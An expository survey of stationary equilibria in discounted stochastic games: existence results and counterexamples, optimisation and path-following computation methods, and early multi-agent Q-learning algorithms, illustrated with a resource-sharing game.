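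Equilibrium can be lost in this limit. Suppose chance draws the state uniformly in each round, whatever two players do. Each gets 1 if both choose A or both choose B, and 0 if one chooses A and the other B. A third action, C, gives 0.75 to whoever uses it and leaves an opponent who chose A or B with 0. For every k, it is an exact equilibrium for both players to use the k-th policy, because they always match and get 1. In the limit they mix independently and match half the time, so each gets 0.5 on average and could get 0.75 by switching to C. Anna Jaśkiewicz and Andrzej Nowak point to the same kind of oscillation in *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games*.

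One can also search for equilibrium payoffs instead of policies. For a guess v at the continuation payoffs, let P_v(s) be the set of Nash equilibrium payoffs of the stage game at state s. A stationary equilibrium corresponds to a v for which v(s) belongs to P_v(s) at every state. These sets need not be convex. If two players want to meet but prefer different places, the stage game may have equilibrium payoffs (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and, when both mix, (1/3, 1/3). The average of the first two, (0.75, 0.75), is not an equilibrium payoff. But a sequence of functions that alternate between the first two on finer and finer intervals converges weakly to (0.75, 0.75), so the set of selections from these payoff sets is neither convex nor closed under weak convergence. Takahashi avoided the convexity problem by tracking policies together with payoffs, but with a continuum of states this brings back the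 problem of oscillating policies.

### Games in which the argument can be repaired

C. J. Himmelberg and co-authors proved in 1976 that stationary equilibria exist in two-player games with separable rewards and transitions. In these games, each player's reward and the probability distribution of the next state are both sums of terms that each depend on the state and one player's action. What a player gains from an action therefore does not depend on what the others do in the same round. For given continuation values v, the equilibria of the stage game are all the combinations of the players' separate best actions, and their payoffs form a convex set. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak's results cover n players.

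The resource game has this form because a player's reward depends only on their own action and each taker adds 1/n to the probability of collapse. If the stock could take any value between 0 and 1, and each player's action added a separate term to the probability density of the next stock, the game would have a stationary equilibrium for any number of players.

Himmelberg and his coauthors required the equilibrium condition to hold only from almost every state. If the distribution of the next state always has a density, strategies that meet this condition can be modified to form an equilibrium from every state. Players switch to stage-game equilibria at the exceptional states, and no continuation payoff changes because play returns to those states with probability zero.

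Jean-François Mertens and T. Parthasarathy showed in 1987 that equilibria in history-dependent policies exist under much more general conditions, and that they can be subgame-perfect, which means they remain equilibria after every history. These policies let players use different stage-game equilibria at the same state after different histories, so no single function of the state has to work for every history.

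A public signal also solves the problem. In *Existence of stationary correlated equilibria with symmetric information for discounted stochastic games* (1992), Nowak and T. E. S. Raghavan let all players observe a fresh random number in each round before they act. The signal has no effect on rewards or transitions, but the players can use it to choose among the stage game's equilibria. In the meeting example, a coin toss between the two places gives each player 0.75 on average, and neither gains by deviating once the coin has landed. With the signal, the sets of attainable payoffs are convex, and a fixed point exists. With n players, at most n+1 equilibria are needed at each state, by Carathéodory's theorem on convex sets.

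The state itself can sometimes take the place of the signal. In *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2017, first presented in 2013), He and Sun write the density of the next state s′ as a finite sum of products. In each product, one factor depends on s′ alone, and the other may depend on the present state and actions but depends on s′ only through some coarser information about it. Within every event of positive probability, the coarser information must leave part of s′ undetermined. They call this a decomposable coarser transition kernel.

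For example, s′ may consist of a capital stock, which depends on what firms did, and a demand shock, whose distribution given the stock comes from a finite list. Let v be a fixed point of the version with a public signal. Players' incentives depend on v only through certain averages over the shock. By a theorem on conditional expectations, some function that picks a true equilibrium payoff at every state has the same averages, so the players can choose their equilibrium by looking at the shock instead of a coin. The shock may affect profits, and its distribution may depend on the previous round's prices if firms choose from finitely many prices. He and Sun also show that this proof method fails if the finite sum is replaced by an infinite one.

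### A game with no stationary approximate equilibrium

Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, showed that a stationary equilibrium need not exist in general, using a turn-based game with deterministic transitions. Apart from an end state in which all rewards are 0, each state consists of a counter showing whose turn it is and an infinite sequence of bits, each +1 or −1. That player chooses L or R. If the game continues, the turn passes to the next player and the first bit is removed from the sequence.

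| First bit | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | reward 0, game continues | reward 0.3, game ends |
| −1 | reward 0.7, game ends | reward 0, game continues |

In addition, the player who moved in the previous round gets 1/γ if the current player chooses L. Discounted by one round, this bonus is worth 1, so continuing is worth ℓ, the probability that the next player chooses L. When the bit is +1, L is worth ℓ and R is worth 0.3, so if the next player's choice is nearly certain, the current player does best to copy it. When the bit is −1, L is worth 0.7 and R is worth ℓ, so the current player does best to do the opposite. The players take turns in a cycle long enough to make rewards from a player's next turn negligible. By Levy's bound, 58 players are enough when γ = 0.9.

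Suppose the game has a stationary equilibrium. Each state has two predecessors, one with +1 in front and one with −1. If ℓ is above 0.4 at a state, the player at its +1 predecessor chooses L almost with certainty, and if ℓ is below 0.6, so does the player at its −1 predecessor. At least one of these conditions always holds, so the player really mixes at no more than one of the two predecessors. A state where the player mixes must also lead to another such state, because a player chooses an action almost with certainty whenever the player at the next state does. If the bits are fair coin tosses, the set of mixing states has half the probability of the set of its successors, because it contains only one of the two predecessors of each successor. The successors are mixing states too, so the probability of mixing is at most half of itself and must be zero.

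At almost every state, then, the player's choice is nearly certain. If we write L as +1 and R as −1, it equals the next player's choice multiplied by the first bit. Changing any one bit of the sequence therefore reverses the choice. With a finite sequence, one could start at the last bit and work backward, but no measurable function of an endless sequence behaves this way. Swapping two bits changes either none of them or two, so it does not change the choice. By the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, an event unaffected by rearranging finitely many coin tosses has probability 0 or 1, so L must have probability 0 or 1. But flipping the first bit turns states with L into states with R without changing their probability, so L must have probability ½.

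The argument still holds with small errors, so for any ε below 1/800 on Levy's scale, no stationary strategy profile is an ε-equilibrium from every state. Rescaling rewards and payoffs to [0,1] multiplies this threshold by γ, because his largest reward is 1/γ, and by 1−γ, which gives about 0.0001 at γ = 0.9. Slightly changing the rewards, the transitions or the discount factor does not restore stationary approximate equilibria.

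The game does have an equilibrium in history-dependent policies. Let the first player's planned action be L, and let each later player's planned action be the previous player's multiplied by the bit that has just dropped off. Every player is then replying optimally. The players can learn from the history where the sequence began, which they cannot learn from the current state. Levy shows that the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium in time-dependent policies, which use the current state and the number of rounds played but no other history, and that arbitrarily small changes to the game remove all time-dependent equilibria.

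### The second example and its replacement

Many economic models assume noisy transitions, in which the next state has a density with respect to one fixed measure, whatever the present state and actions. Such transitions are called absolutely continuous. Levy's paper included a second example meant to show that stationary equilibria can fail to exist under this assumption too, but Andrew McLennan found an error in it. The construction used a one-round game with a circle of equilibria, and Levy had overlooked some of the equilibria that appear when the game's payoffs change slightly. McLennan also proved that no other one-round game could repair the construction.

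*Corrigendum to “Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium”* (Levy and McLennan, 2015) presents a new example by Levy, with eight players and states t from 0 to 1. The game ends at t = 1. From any earlier t, play moves either to a uniformly random point between t and 1 or straight to 1. Rewards are proportional to 1−t.

At each state, players A and B play a small game whose outcome largely determines the rewards of two others, C and D. The game's equilibria form a path along which the rewards of C and D trace three sides of a square, from (−1, 1) through (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (−1, −1), up to a reversal of sign. No equilibrium gives both C and D 0, although (0, 0) is the average of two opposite corners. A tiny change in the payoffs of A and B eliminates every equilibrium except one near a chosen corner. Two more players, E and F, choose the corner, and their incentives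 depend on the signs of C's and D's expected future payoffs. C's and D's current rewards therefore have the opposite signs to their expected future payoffs.

Let W(t) be the vector of C's and D's equilibrium payoffs, added up over all states from t to 1. As t rises, payoffs that point against W drop out of the sum, so W gets longer. But W(1) = 0, because no states are left to add up, so W would have to be 0 throughout. This is impossible, because C and D never both have a payoff of 0 before the end.

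The contradiction might not arise if E or F were indifferent, since A and B could then settle at a point between the corners. Indifference occurs when W lies exactly on a border between two sign regions. Levy and McLennan therefore tilt the borders by an amount that varies with t as erratically as the path of a Brownian motion. The direction of W is differentiable at almost every t, so it can coincide with a border only on a set of states of measure zero. The game has no stationary equilibrium for any discount factor between 0 and 1, whereas Levy's deterministic game has to be built for a particular discount factor.

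A public signal that chose opposite corners with equal probability would resolve the difficulty. He and Sun show why the state cannot serve as this signal. When the current state is t, the density of the next state is positive above t and zero below it. Since this holds for every t, the densities together determine the next state exactly, and no undetermined part of it remains to randomize between the corners.

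### Approximate equilibria under absolute continuity

Players who tolerate small losses can imitate the coin. In Levy and McLennan's game, they can divide the states into very short intervals and alternate between opposite corners from one interval to the next. W then stays close to 0, and E and F lose almost nothing by sometimes making the wrong choice.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove a general theorem of this kind, which removes a technical condition from an earlier theorem of Nowak's. They assume that each player's action set is compact (any finite set is), that rewards are bounded and vary continuously with the actions, and that the distribution of the next state has a density with respect to a fixed probability measure. They also assume that as the actions converge, the total absolute difference between the corresponding densities shrinks to 0. For every ε > 0, such a game has a stationary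 ε-equilibrium from every state.

The proof divides the states into countably many cells. Within each cell, rewards and densities differ from those of a representative state by less than δ. Replacing every state by its representative gives a game with countably many states, which has an exact stationary equilibrium. With rewards in [0,1], the replacement changes any payoff by at most δ/(1−γ), so the same policies form a 2δ/(1−γ)-equilibrium of the original game. At γ = 0.9, a δ of 0.0005 gives ε = 0.01. The policies are constant on each cell, but the cells become finer as ε shrinks, so the policies may oscillate like those in the matching example, and their limit need not be a Nash equilibrium. In that example, the pair's joint behaviour converges to a fair choice between "both A" and "both B", which is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players do not randomise independently.

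Levy's deterministic game does not satisfy the density assumption. Two different bit sequences, however similar, lead with certainty to different states unless they differ only in the first bit. The distributions of the next state are therefore as far apart as two distributions can be, and they cannot be grouped into countably many cells of similar distributions.

| States and transitions | Stationary ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0 | Exact stationary equilibrium |
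|---|---|---|
| Finitely or countably many states | always | always |
| Continuum, next state has a density | always | not always (Levy and McLennan) |
| Continuum, next state has a density, and either rewards and transitions are separable or He and Sun's condition holds | always | always |
| Continuum, deterministic transitions | not always (Levy) | not always (Levy) |

The results in the table are for games with bounded rewards, compact action sets, and rewards and transitions that are continuous in the actions. Less is known about time-dependent policies. Levy wrote in 2013 that nobody knew whether every game with absolutely continuous transitions has an equilibrium in such policies, and that two published proofs that a subgame-perfect one always exists were wrong.

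A later claim that exact stationary equilibria always exist under absolute continuity has not held up. Fu and Page (2022), in *Discounted stochastic games, the 3M property and stationary Markov perfect equilibria*, claimed that the usual assumptions guarantee the fixed point that yields such an equilibrium. In *Corrigendum to “Discounted Stochastic Games”* (2023), they conceded that the proof was wrong and restricted the claim to games in which the fixed measure on states has no atoms (single states with positive weight).

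The restricted claim still conflicts with the example of Levy and McLennan. The only atom in that example is the end state t = 1, which we can replace with an interval of end states where all rewards are 0 and play moves at random forever. This changes nothing for the players before the end, so the new game has no stationary equilibrium either, although its measure has no atoms. The meeting example contradicts a key step of Fu and Page's new proof, which is that the long-run average of a sequence of equilibrium payoff functions is an equilibrium payoff at almost every state. If the k-th function gives (1, 0.5) or (0.5, 1) depending on the k-th binary digit of the state, the average is (0.75, 0.75) at almost every state, which is not an equilibrium payoff.

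## Equilibrium as an optimisation problem and as a path, 1986 to 2026

The proofs of Fink and Takahashi do not show how to find an equilibrium, so from 1986 on researchers rewrote the search as a minimisation problem whose minimum is always 0. Later work instead starts from a game with one obvious equilibrium, gradually deforms that game into the one of interest, and follows the equilibrium as it moves.

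### The nonlinear programme

Herings and Peeters (2000), in *Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, trace the minimisation approach to Breton, Filar, Haurie and Schultz in 1986 and to a 1991 article by Filar, Schultz, Thuijsman and Vrieze. The unknowns are a stationary profile π and a number vᵢ(s) for each player and state, the same pair that Takahashi used in his existence proof. As there, qᵢ(s, b) stands for what player i gets on average from choosing b now if the numbers vᵢ are right about the future. The programme is to minimise

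f(v, π) = Σᵢ Σₛ gᵢ(s), where gᵢ(s) = vᵢ(s) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | s)·qᵢ(s, b),

subject to qᵢ(s, b) ≤ vᵢ(s) for every player, state and action. The constraints require that no single action beats vᵢ(s). The gap gᵢ(s) is the amount by which vᵢ(s) exceeds what the profile yields in one step plus the discounted values.

No gap can be negative, because the average of numbers that are at most vᵢ(s) is also at most vᵢ(s). So f is never below 0. If π is an equilibrium from every state, we can set v equal to its payoffs V(π). No action then has a one-step gain, so the constraints hold, and every gap is 0 because payoffs satisfy their own linear equations. Conversely, if f = 0, every gap is 0 and v solves those equations, so v = V(π). The constraints then rule out one-step gains, so π is an equilibrium from every state. The minimum is therefore 0, and f reaches it exactly when π is a stationary equilibrium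 and v = V(π).

A small positive value is informative too. By the constraints and the usual summation over rounds, vᵢ(s) is at least as much as player i can earn from s with any policy against π₋ᵢ. The gaps measure how far vᵢ(s) lies above what i actually earns:

vᵢ(s) − Vᵢ(s, π) = E[ gᵢ(s₀) + γ·gᵢ(s₁) + γ²·gᵢ(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

If f = δ, no gap exceeds δ, so this difference is at most δ/(1−γ) and π is a δ/(1−γ)-equilibrium from every state. Summing the gaps over players in the same calculation shows that NashConv, the sum of all players' gains, is also at most δ/(1−γ).

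When all players restrain in the ten-player resource game, the smallest v that satisfies the constraints in the healthy state is 10/19, the payoff of a lone taker. Restraint yields 0.05 + 0.9 × 10/19, so each player's gap is 0.0026 and the objective is 0.026. Dividing by 1−γ = 0.1 gives 0.026 per player and 0.26 in total. These are exactly the profile's largest gain and its NashConv, because the game never leaves the healthy state when everyone restrains.

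### Why descent can stop in the wrong place

The programme cannot be convex. The minimisers of a convex programme form a convex set, but the five-player resource game has three separate equilibria, and the profiles between them are not equilibria. The formulas also become more complicated as the number of players n grows, because each constraint multiplies the probabilities of the n−1 other players by a value. A constraint can therefore have degree n, and the objective can have degree n+1. Herings and Peeters describe the constraints as linear, but Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2014) point out in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games* that they are quadratic even with two players. In an arbitrary game with ten players and two actions each, every constraint also sums over 512 joint actions of the others.

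A descent method finds a local minimum, where the objective need not be 0. In the ten-player game, all-restrain is a local minimum with a nonzero objective. Suppose one player starts to take with a small probability x, and we choose the values v as low as the constraints allow. That player's own gap falls by about 0.0026x. But the other nine can now expect less from the resource, so restraint becomes a worse choice for them and each of their gaps rises by about 0.022x. The total rises by about 0.2x. To first order, the effects of several players add up, so every small change of the profile raises the objective.

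Suppose all ten players take with the same probability. As that probability rises from 0 to 1, the objective climbs from 0.026 to about 0.2, at a probability near 0.29, and then falls to 0. A descent that starts near all-restrain ends there with an objective of 0.026. The objective alone guarantees only a 0.26-equilibrium, but each player's gap is 0.0026, so the profile is a 0.026-equilibrium. Prasad and colleagues cite a related programme for two-player zero-sum games in which every local minimum is global, so plain descent is enough. They note that this fails for general rewards, even with two players.

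### Conditions for the right solutions, and two algorithms

Prasad and colleagues split the programme into one small problem for each player and state. A pair (v, π) that satisfies the constraints corresponds to an equilibrium if and only if

πᵢ(b | s)·( qᵢ(s, b) − vᵢ(s) ) = 0 for every player, state and action.

Each action must either have probability 0 or be worth exactly vᵢ(s). The objective multiplies each action's probability by the amount its value falls short of vᵢ(s) and adds up the results. No term can be negative, so the objective is 0 only if every term is 0. All-restrain with ten players fails this condition because every player uses an action worth 0.0026 less than v.

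Their two algorithms run a "critic", which estimates the payoffs of the current profile, alongside an "actor", which changes the profile much more slowly. The actor changes πᵢ(b | s) by a small step proportional to

√πᵢ(b | s) · | qᵢ(s, b) − vᵢ(s) |,

in whichever direction lowers f, and then restores the probabilities to a valid distribution. The step vanishes exactly when the product in the condition above does. The first algorithm, OFF-SGSP, computes everything from the full table of rewards and transitions, and its cost per iteration grows exponentially with the number of players. The second, ON-SGSP, learns from play. Each player observes the state and everybody's actions and rewards, and needs only 2A+1 multiplications per round for its own policy step, where A is its number of actions. No bound on the number of rounds accompanies this figure.

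The convergence theorem assumes that play can get from any state to any other under every profile. Prasad and colleagues treat two other difficulties more lightly. They assume away the false resting points created by a smoothed sign function. To push the profile off unstable resting points, they rely on a small fixed offset added to every action's probability at intervals.

The proof that resting points with a profitable unused action are unstable has a more serious problem. Its claim that raising the action's probability lowers f is based on player i's own gain. But the paper's formula for the derivative of f sums the changes for all players, so the actor makes an action more likely when it raises the sum of their payoffs, whether or not it benefits the player who chooses it.

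In the ten-player resource game at all-restrain, with v equal to the actual payoff of 0.5, a player who takes once gains 0.005 and reduces each of the nine others' payoffs by 0.045. The sum is −0.4, so the algorithm lowers the probability of taking. Near all-take, a player who restrains once loses 0.041 while the others gain 0.009 each. The sum is +0.04, so the algorithm raises the probability of restraint. It therefore moves away from the only equilibrium, all-take, and settles at all-restrain if it starts near there. The game violates the assumption about reaching every state, but adding tiny probabilities of recovery and spontaneous collapse fixes this without changing any of the signs. So the theorem does not hold as generally as the paper claims, although the players may well prefer all-restrain.

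The paper's two experiments, each with two players, did not reveal this flaw. The first is a one-state game with two equilibria. ON-SGSP reached one of them in all 100 runs, while Nash Q-learning, an earlier method that solves a one-round game at every step, failed in 95. In the second, two players on a 30-by-30 grid try to stay close together. Each state records both positions, so there are 900 × 900 = 810,000 states. ON-SGSP kept the players within a 4-by-4 area after about 20 million rounds, while Nash Q-learning had them within an 8-by-8 area after 50 million. Running 50 million rounds took ON-SGSP 42 minutes and Nash Q-learning nearly 50 hours.

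This is an impressive speed, but both players in the grid game receive the same reward, so any change that raises the sum of their payoffs also raises each player's own payoff. The paper reports the distance between the players rather than what either could gain by deviating, so we cannot say which ε the final profile achieves.

### Following a path of equilibria

Herings and Peeters adapted John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's method for choosing among the equilibria of one-round games. All players start with the same prior, a stationary profile of how each is expected to behave. For each t between 0 and 1, the method defines an artificial game in which each player believes that in every round, independently of other rounds, the others all follow the prior with probability 1−t and their actual policies with probability t. At t = 0 nobody's payoff depends on the others' actual policies, so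 the game splits into n one-player problems, and in almost all games each has a single best policy. At t = 1 the artificial game is the original one.

For almost all games and priors, the equilibria of these artificial games form finitely many curves, which are either closed loops or have their ends at t = 0 or t = 1. Only one equilibrium exists at t = 0. The curve that begins there cannot return to t = 0, so it ends at t = 1, at an equilibrium of the original game. Every other open curve has both ends at t = 1 and so joins two equilibria of the original game. The number of stationary equilibria is therefore odd for almost all games.

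In the five-player resource game we can draw the curves by hand. Let p be the prior probability that a player takes while the resource is healthy. Restraint is optimal exactly when each of the others takes with probability at most 1/9. If p is below 1/9, everyone restrains at t = 0. Raising t makes the others look more restrained, so the path runs straight to all-restrain. If p is above 1/9, the path runs straight to all-take. A uniform prior (p = 1/2) therefore leads to the all-take equilibrium, worth 0.1 to each player, rather than the all-restrain equilibrium, worth 0.5.

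With p = 0, the path leads to all-restrain, and a second curve joins the other two equilibria. It starts at the mixed equilibrium, in which everyone takes with probability 1/9, and runs backward in t. As t falls, the players must take more often to keep the perceived probability at 1/9. At t = 1/9 they take with certainty, and the curve turns and follows all-take back to t = 1.

Since a curve can turn back in this way, the programs follow the curve itself, even where t falls, instead of raising t in small steps and solving again each time. The curve has a kink wherever a player starts or stops using an action. Herings and Peeters remove the kinks with one variable per action. When the variable is positive, its square is the action's probability, and when it is negative, its square is what the player would lose by using the action. Exact methods that jump from corner to corner work for two-player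 one-round games but do not carry over directly to stochastic games. Parthasarathy and Raghavan found a two-player stochastic game with rational rewards and transition probabilities whose only equilibrium involves irrational probabilities.

"Almost all games" leaves out exceptional cases, and games with many equal payoffs, which are common in applications, can be among them. Eibelshäuser, Klockmann and colleagues, in *The Logarithmic Stochastic Tracing Procedure*, published in 2023, close this gap by adding a term to each player's payoff,

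(1−t)·η·Σ_b ν_b·log πᵢ(b | s),

with positive constants η and ν_b. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so nobody abandons an action entirely before t = 1, and the path has no kinks. For any game, almost every choice of the weights ν_b also prevents the path from branching. In practice, setting them all to 1 caused no trouble. Dang, Herings and Li (2022), in *An Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, use a similar term but fade out the game itself at the start of the path, so the path can begin at any profile that gives every action positive probability, with no problem to solve first.

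Eibelshäuser and Poensgen introduced a logit path in 2019 that needs no prior. Each player chooses action b with probability proportional to exp(λ·qᵢ(s, b)), where the v in qᵢ is the payoff of the profile itself. At λ = 0 everyone plays uniformly at random, and as λ grows without limit the path approaches a stationary equilibrium. The free package sGameSolver implements both the logit and the logarithmic path. Its documentation describes the logit path as more robust, while the logarithmic path can be used to search for several equilibria by starting from different priors.

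### How large a game these methods can solve

The table gives average times for random games, except for the grid game in the last row. The computers and the methods of sampling the games differ, so only large differences in time are meaningful.

| Work | Players | States | Actions per player and state | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herings and Peeters | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 seconds |
| Dang and colleagues | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 h 51 min |
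| Dang and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 h 40 min |
| Eibelshäuser and colleagues | 2 | 800 | 2 | 49 min |
| Eibelshäuser and colleagues | 5 | 20 | 8 | 51 min |
| Eibelshäuser and colleagues | 5 | 200 | 2 | 6 h 40 min |
| Prasad and colleagues (learning from play) | 2 | 810,000 | up to 5 | 42 min |

Dang and colleagues set 95 per cent of the payoffs to 0 in their largest games, but still abandoned the case with five players, eight states and eight actions after 30,000 seconds. They also compared their path method with PATH, a widely used general solver for systems like the equilibrium conditions. PATH was faster whenever it succeeded, but it solved only nine of ten random games with two players, two states and five actions, and four of ten with five players, while the path method solved them all.

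The number of players limits these methods. With 200 states and two actions, Eibelshäuser and colleagues needed 34 seconds on average for two players, 7 minutes for three, 53 minutes for four and 6.7 hours for five. Each extra player doubled the number of joint actions but multiplied the time by 7 to 12. If each further player multiplied the time by eight, ten players would take about 25 years. That estimate is for games with arbitrary tables, and a rule as simple as the one in the resource game would remove much of the computation. For arbitrary games, Dang and colleagues can state how much computation each step along their path takes, but they know of no bound on the number of steps.

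## Learning from stage games, 1994 to 2005

The path methods need the full table of rewards and transitions at the start, which players in an unfamiliar game do not have. In the 1990s, researchers in artificial intelligence began to ask whether players could find an equilibrium through play. Their main idea was to estimate the stage game at each state from experience and solve it again as the estimates improved. This works for two players with opposed interests. With general rewards, the first convergence proofs needed narrow conditions, and in 2005 researchers used a two-state game to show that the approach cannot find stationary equilibria in general.

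The starting point was Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989 for a single player. The player keeps a number Q(s, b) for each state and action, an estimate of the payoff from choosing b in s and acting optimally afterwards. After choosing b in s, receiving the reward r and arriving in s′, the player replaces Q(s, b) with

(1−α)·Q(s, b) + α·[ (1−γ)·r + γ·max over c of Q(s′, c) ],

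where the learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities do not appear, because likely next states simply turn up more often. The estimates converge to the true values if the player tries every action in every state infinitely often and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

### Minimax-Q

When two players act at once, the value of an action depends on what the opponent does. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Littman (1994) therefore stored a value Q(s, a, o) for each state and pair of actions in a two-player zero-sum game. His algorithm, minimax-Q, replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update with the value of the matrix game at the next state s′. Linear programming finds this value and an optimal mixed action, which becomes the learner's policy at s′. Minimax-Q thus applies Shapley's contraction to sampled rounds of play instead of a known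 table of rewards and transition probabilities.

Littman tested minimax-Q on a simplified soccer game on a grid of four rows and five columns. In each round, both players move one square or stand still, and the two moves take effect in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the other player gets or keeps the ball. Carrying the ball into the goal scores a point, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The state records both positions and who has the ball, which gives 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 states. A defender who can predict the attacker's moves can block the attacker forever, so a good attacker has to randomise.

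Littman trained four policies for a million rounds each, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's action. For each algorithm, he trained one policy against a random opponent and the other against a learner using the same algorithm. He then froze the policies and measured how many games they won. The challenger in the last column is a new Q-learner trained against the frozen policy.

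| Method | Trained against | Won against random play | Won against a hand-written policy | Won against a challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | random play | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | minimax-Q | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | random play | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% |

The last column comes closest to testing for an ε-equilibrium, because a challenger searches for the most profitable deviation against a fixed policy. The Q-learners won no games against their challengers, because their policies were deterministic and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. One of them had beaten the hand-written policy in three games out of four, but only because its defence happened to suit that opponent. The minimax-Q policies also lost to their challengers more often than they won. An optimal policy would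 break even, so a million rounds had not been enough to learn one.

In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that he could not prove in 1994 that minimax-Q converges. He and Csaba Szepesvári later found sufficient conditions for convergence, which minimax-Q satisfies. He also acknowledges that an uncooperative opponent may keep the learner in a small part of the state space, leaving it with a poor policy everywhere else. He considers R-Max, introduced in 2002, a major improvement. R-Max builds a model of the game from experience and treats rarely visited states as if they gave the highest possible reward, which leads the learner to visit them. It plays nearly optimally in all but a polynomial number of rounds, and later value-based methods have tighter bounds.

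### Nash Q-learning

Junling Hu and Michael Wellman extended the idea to general rewards in 1998 and gave the full account five years later. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, store a number Qᵢ(s, a) for each player i, state s and joint action a. After each round, the learner replaces it with

(1−α)·Qᵢ(s, a) + α·[ (1−γ)·rᵢ + γ·Nashᵢ(s′) ],

where Nashᵢ(s′) is player i's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game whose payoffs are Q₁(s′, ·), …, Qₙ(s′, ·). To compute it, each learner needs everybody's payoffs, and therefore keeps n tables and observes all actions and rewards. In the ten-player resource game, that makes 10 × 2,048 = 20,480 numbers for each learner. With a hundred players it would be about 2.5 × 10³².

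The convergence proof of 1998 relied on a lemma stating that the update is a contraction. Michael Bowling showed in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that the proof of the lemma was incomplete, gave a counterexample and proposed stronger assumptions. In the form that later papers use, the theorem requires one of two things:

- Every stage game that arises during learning has a global optimum, a joint policy that gives each player the highest payoff available to them in that game, and the learners always use its payoffs.
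- Every stage game that arises has a saddle point, a Nash equilibrium in which a departure by the other players never hurts a player who stays, and the learners always use its payoffs.

Each condition restores the contraction. Suppose two sets of tables, Q and Q′, differ by at most d in every entry. With global optima, player i's payoff is the largest entry in their own table, and the largest entries of Qᵢ and Q′ᵢ differ by at most d. With saddle points, let σ be the one for Q and τ the one for Q′. Then

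Qᵢ(σ) ≤ Qᵢ(σᵢ, τ₋ᵢ) ≤ Q′ᵢ(σᵢ, τ₋ᵢ) + d ≤ Q′ᵢ(τ) + d.

The first step holds because player i cannot lose when the others depart from σ, and the last holds because τ is an equilibrium. Swapping Q and Q′ gives the opposite bound. If σ is a global optimum and τ is a saddle point, the first step fails, so learners must not switch between the two types of equilibrium.

Games in which all players have the same rewards have a global optimum at each stage, and in two-player zero-sum games every equilibrium is a saddle point. Few other games satisfy either condition throughout. The meeting game, with equilibrium payoffs (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (1/3, 1/3), satisfies neither, because the players disagree about the best outcome and either player can be worse off if the other deviates from any of the three equilibria.

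The resource game always satisfies one of the conditions, but not always the same one. If n players expect the healthy state to be worth more than n/18, all-restrain is a global optimum, since even a lone taker gets less. If they expect less than that, all-take is a saddle point, since nobody gains by restraining and everyone benefits when someone else restrains. Suppose ten players start from an estimate of 1 and apply the Nash update repeatedly to the exact table. For 21 updates, the estimate falls toward 0.5 and all-restrain is the stage equilibrium. Once the estimate is below 10/18, all-take replaces all-restrain, and the next update gives 0.1, the payoff of the only exact stationary equilibrium. The run converges even though this switch violates the theorem's condition.

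Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, calls the conditions restrictive, but other papers have reused them. *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) relies on them for games between large coalitions. Zehfroosh and Tanner (2020), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games*, keep them for a two-player variant that updates an entry only after several trials of the same joint action, and they bound the number of rounds with poor play. They count a round as good if each player's payoff is at most ε below the Nash payoff, which is a weaker requirement than ε-equilibrium. In the resource game with a hundred players, all-restrain would meet it because the payoff of 0.5 exceeds the Nash payoff of 0.1, although a player who deviates gains 0.417.

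### Two grid games

Hu and Wellman tested Nash Q-learning in two games on a three-by-three grid. Two players start in the bottom corners. Reaching a goal earns 100 and ends the game, and players who collide each lose 1 and step back. In the first game, each player's goal is the top corner diagonally opposite. The players can arrive together after four moves by many pairs of paths, but all equilibria have the same action values.

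In the second game, both players are trying to reach the middle square of the top row, and both earn the reward if they arrive together. The safe route runs through the middle square of the bottom row, which has room for only one player. The other route goes straight up from the player's corner, through a barrier that lets a player pass only half the time. If one player takes the safe route and the other tries the barrier, the first always gets the reward and the second gets it half the time. There are two equilibria of this kind, one favouring each player. In a third equilibrium, each player tries the safe route with probability 0.97, so they collide repeatedly and each gets about half of what a favoured player would. The game therefore has three different equilibrium Q-functions.

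The stage games that arose during learning violated the convergence conditions in both grid games. Learning still converged consistently in the first game but sometimes failed in the second, and Zehfroosh and Tanner put the success rates at close to 100 per cent and 79 per cent. The failures probably occur because the second game's three equilibria assign different payoffs to the same position, so the learner's estimates move in different directions depending on which equilibrium it uses in its update. Nash Q-learning failed far more often in the one-state game that Prasad and colleagues used. In the grid games, however, pairs of Nash Q-learners were more likely than pairs of ordinary Q-learners to find a jointly optimal path, and both players did better even when only one of them used Nash Q-learning.

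### A game in which action values are not enough

Nash Q-learning and its relatives derive the players' policies from the action values Qᵢ(s, a) alone. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, constructed a turn-based game in which this is impossible. Player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 in state 2, the transitions are deterministic, and γ = 3/4. The table shows the rewards divided by 3, so they lie between 0 and 1.

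| State and chooser | Action | Reward of player 1 | Reward of player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (player 1) | keep | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (player 1) | send | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 (player 2) | keep | 1 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 2 (player 2) | send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

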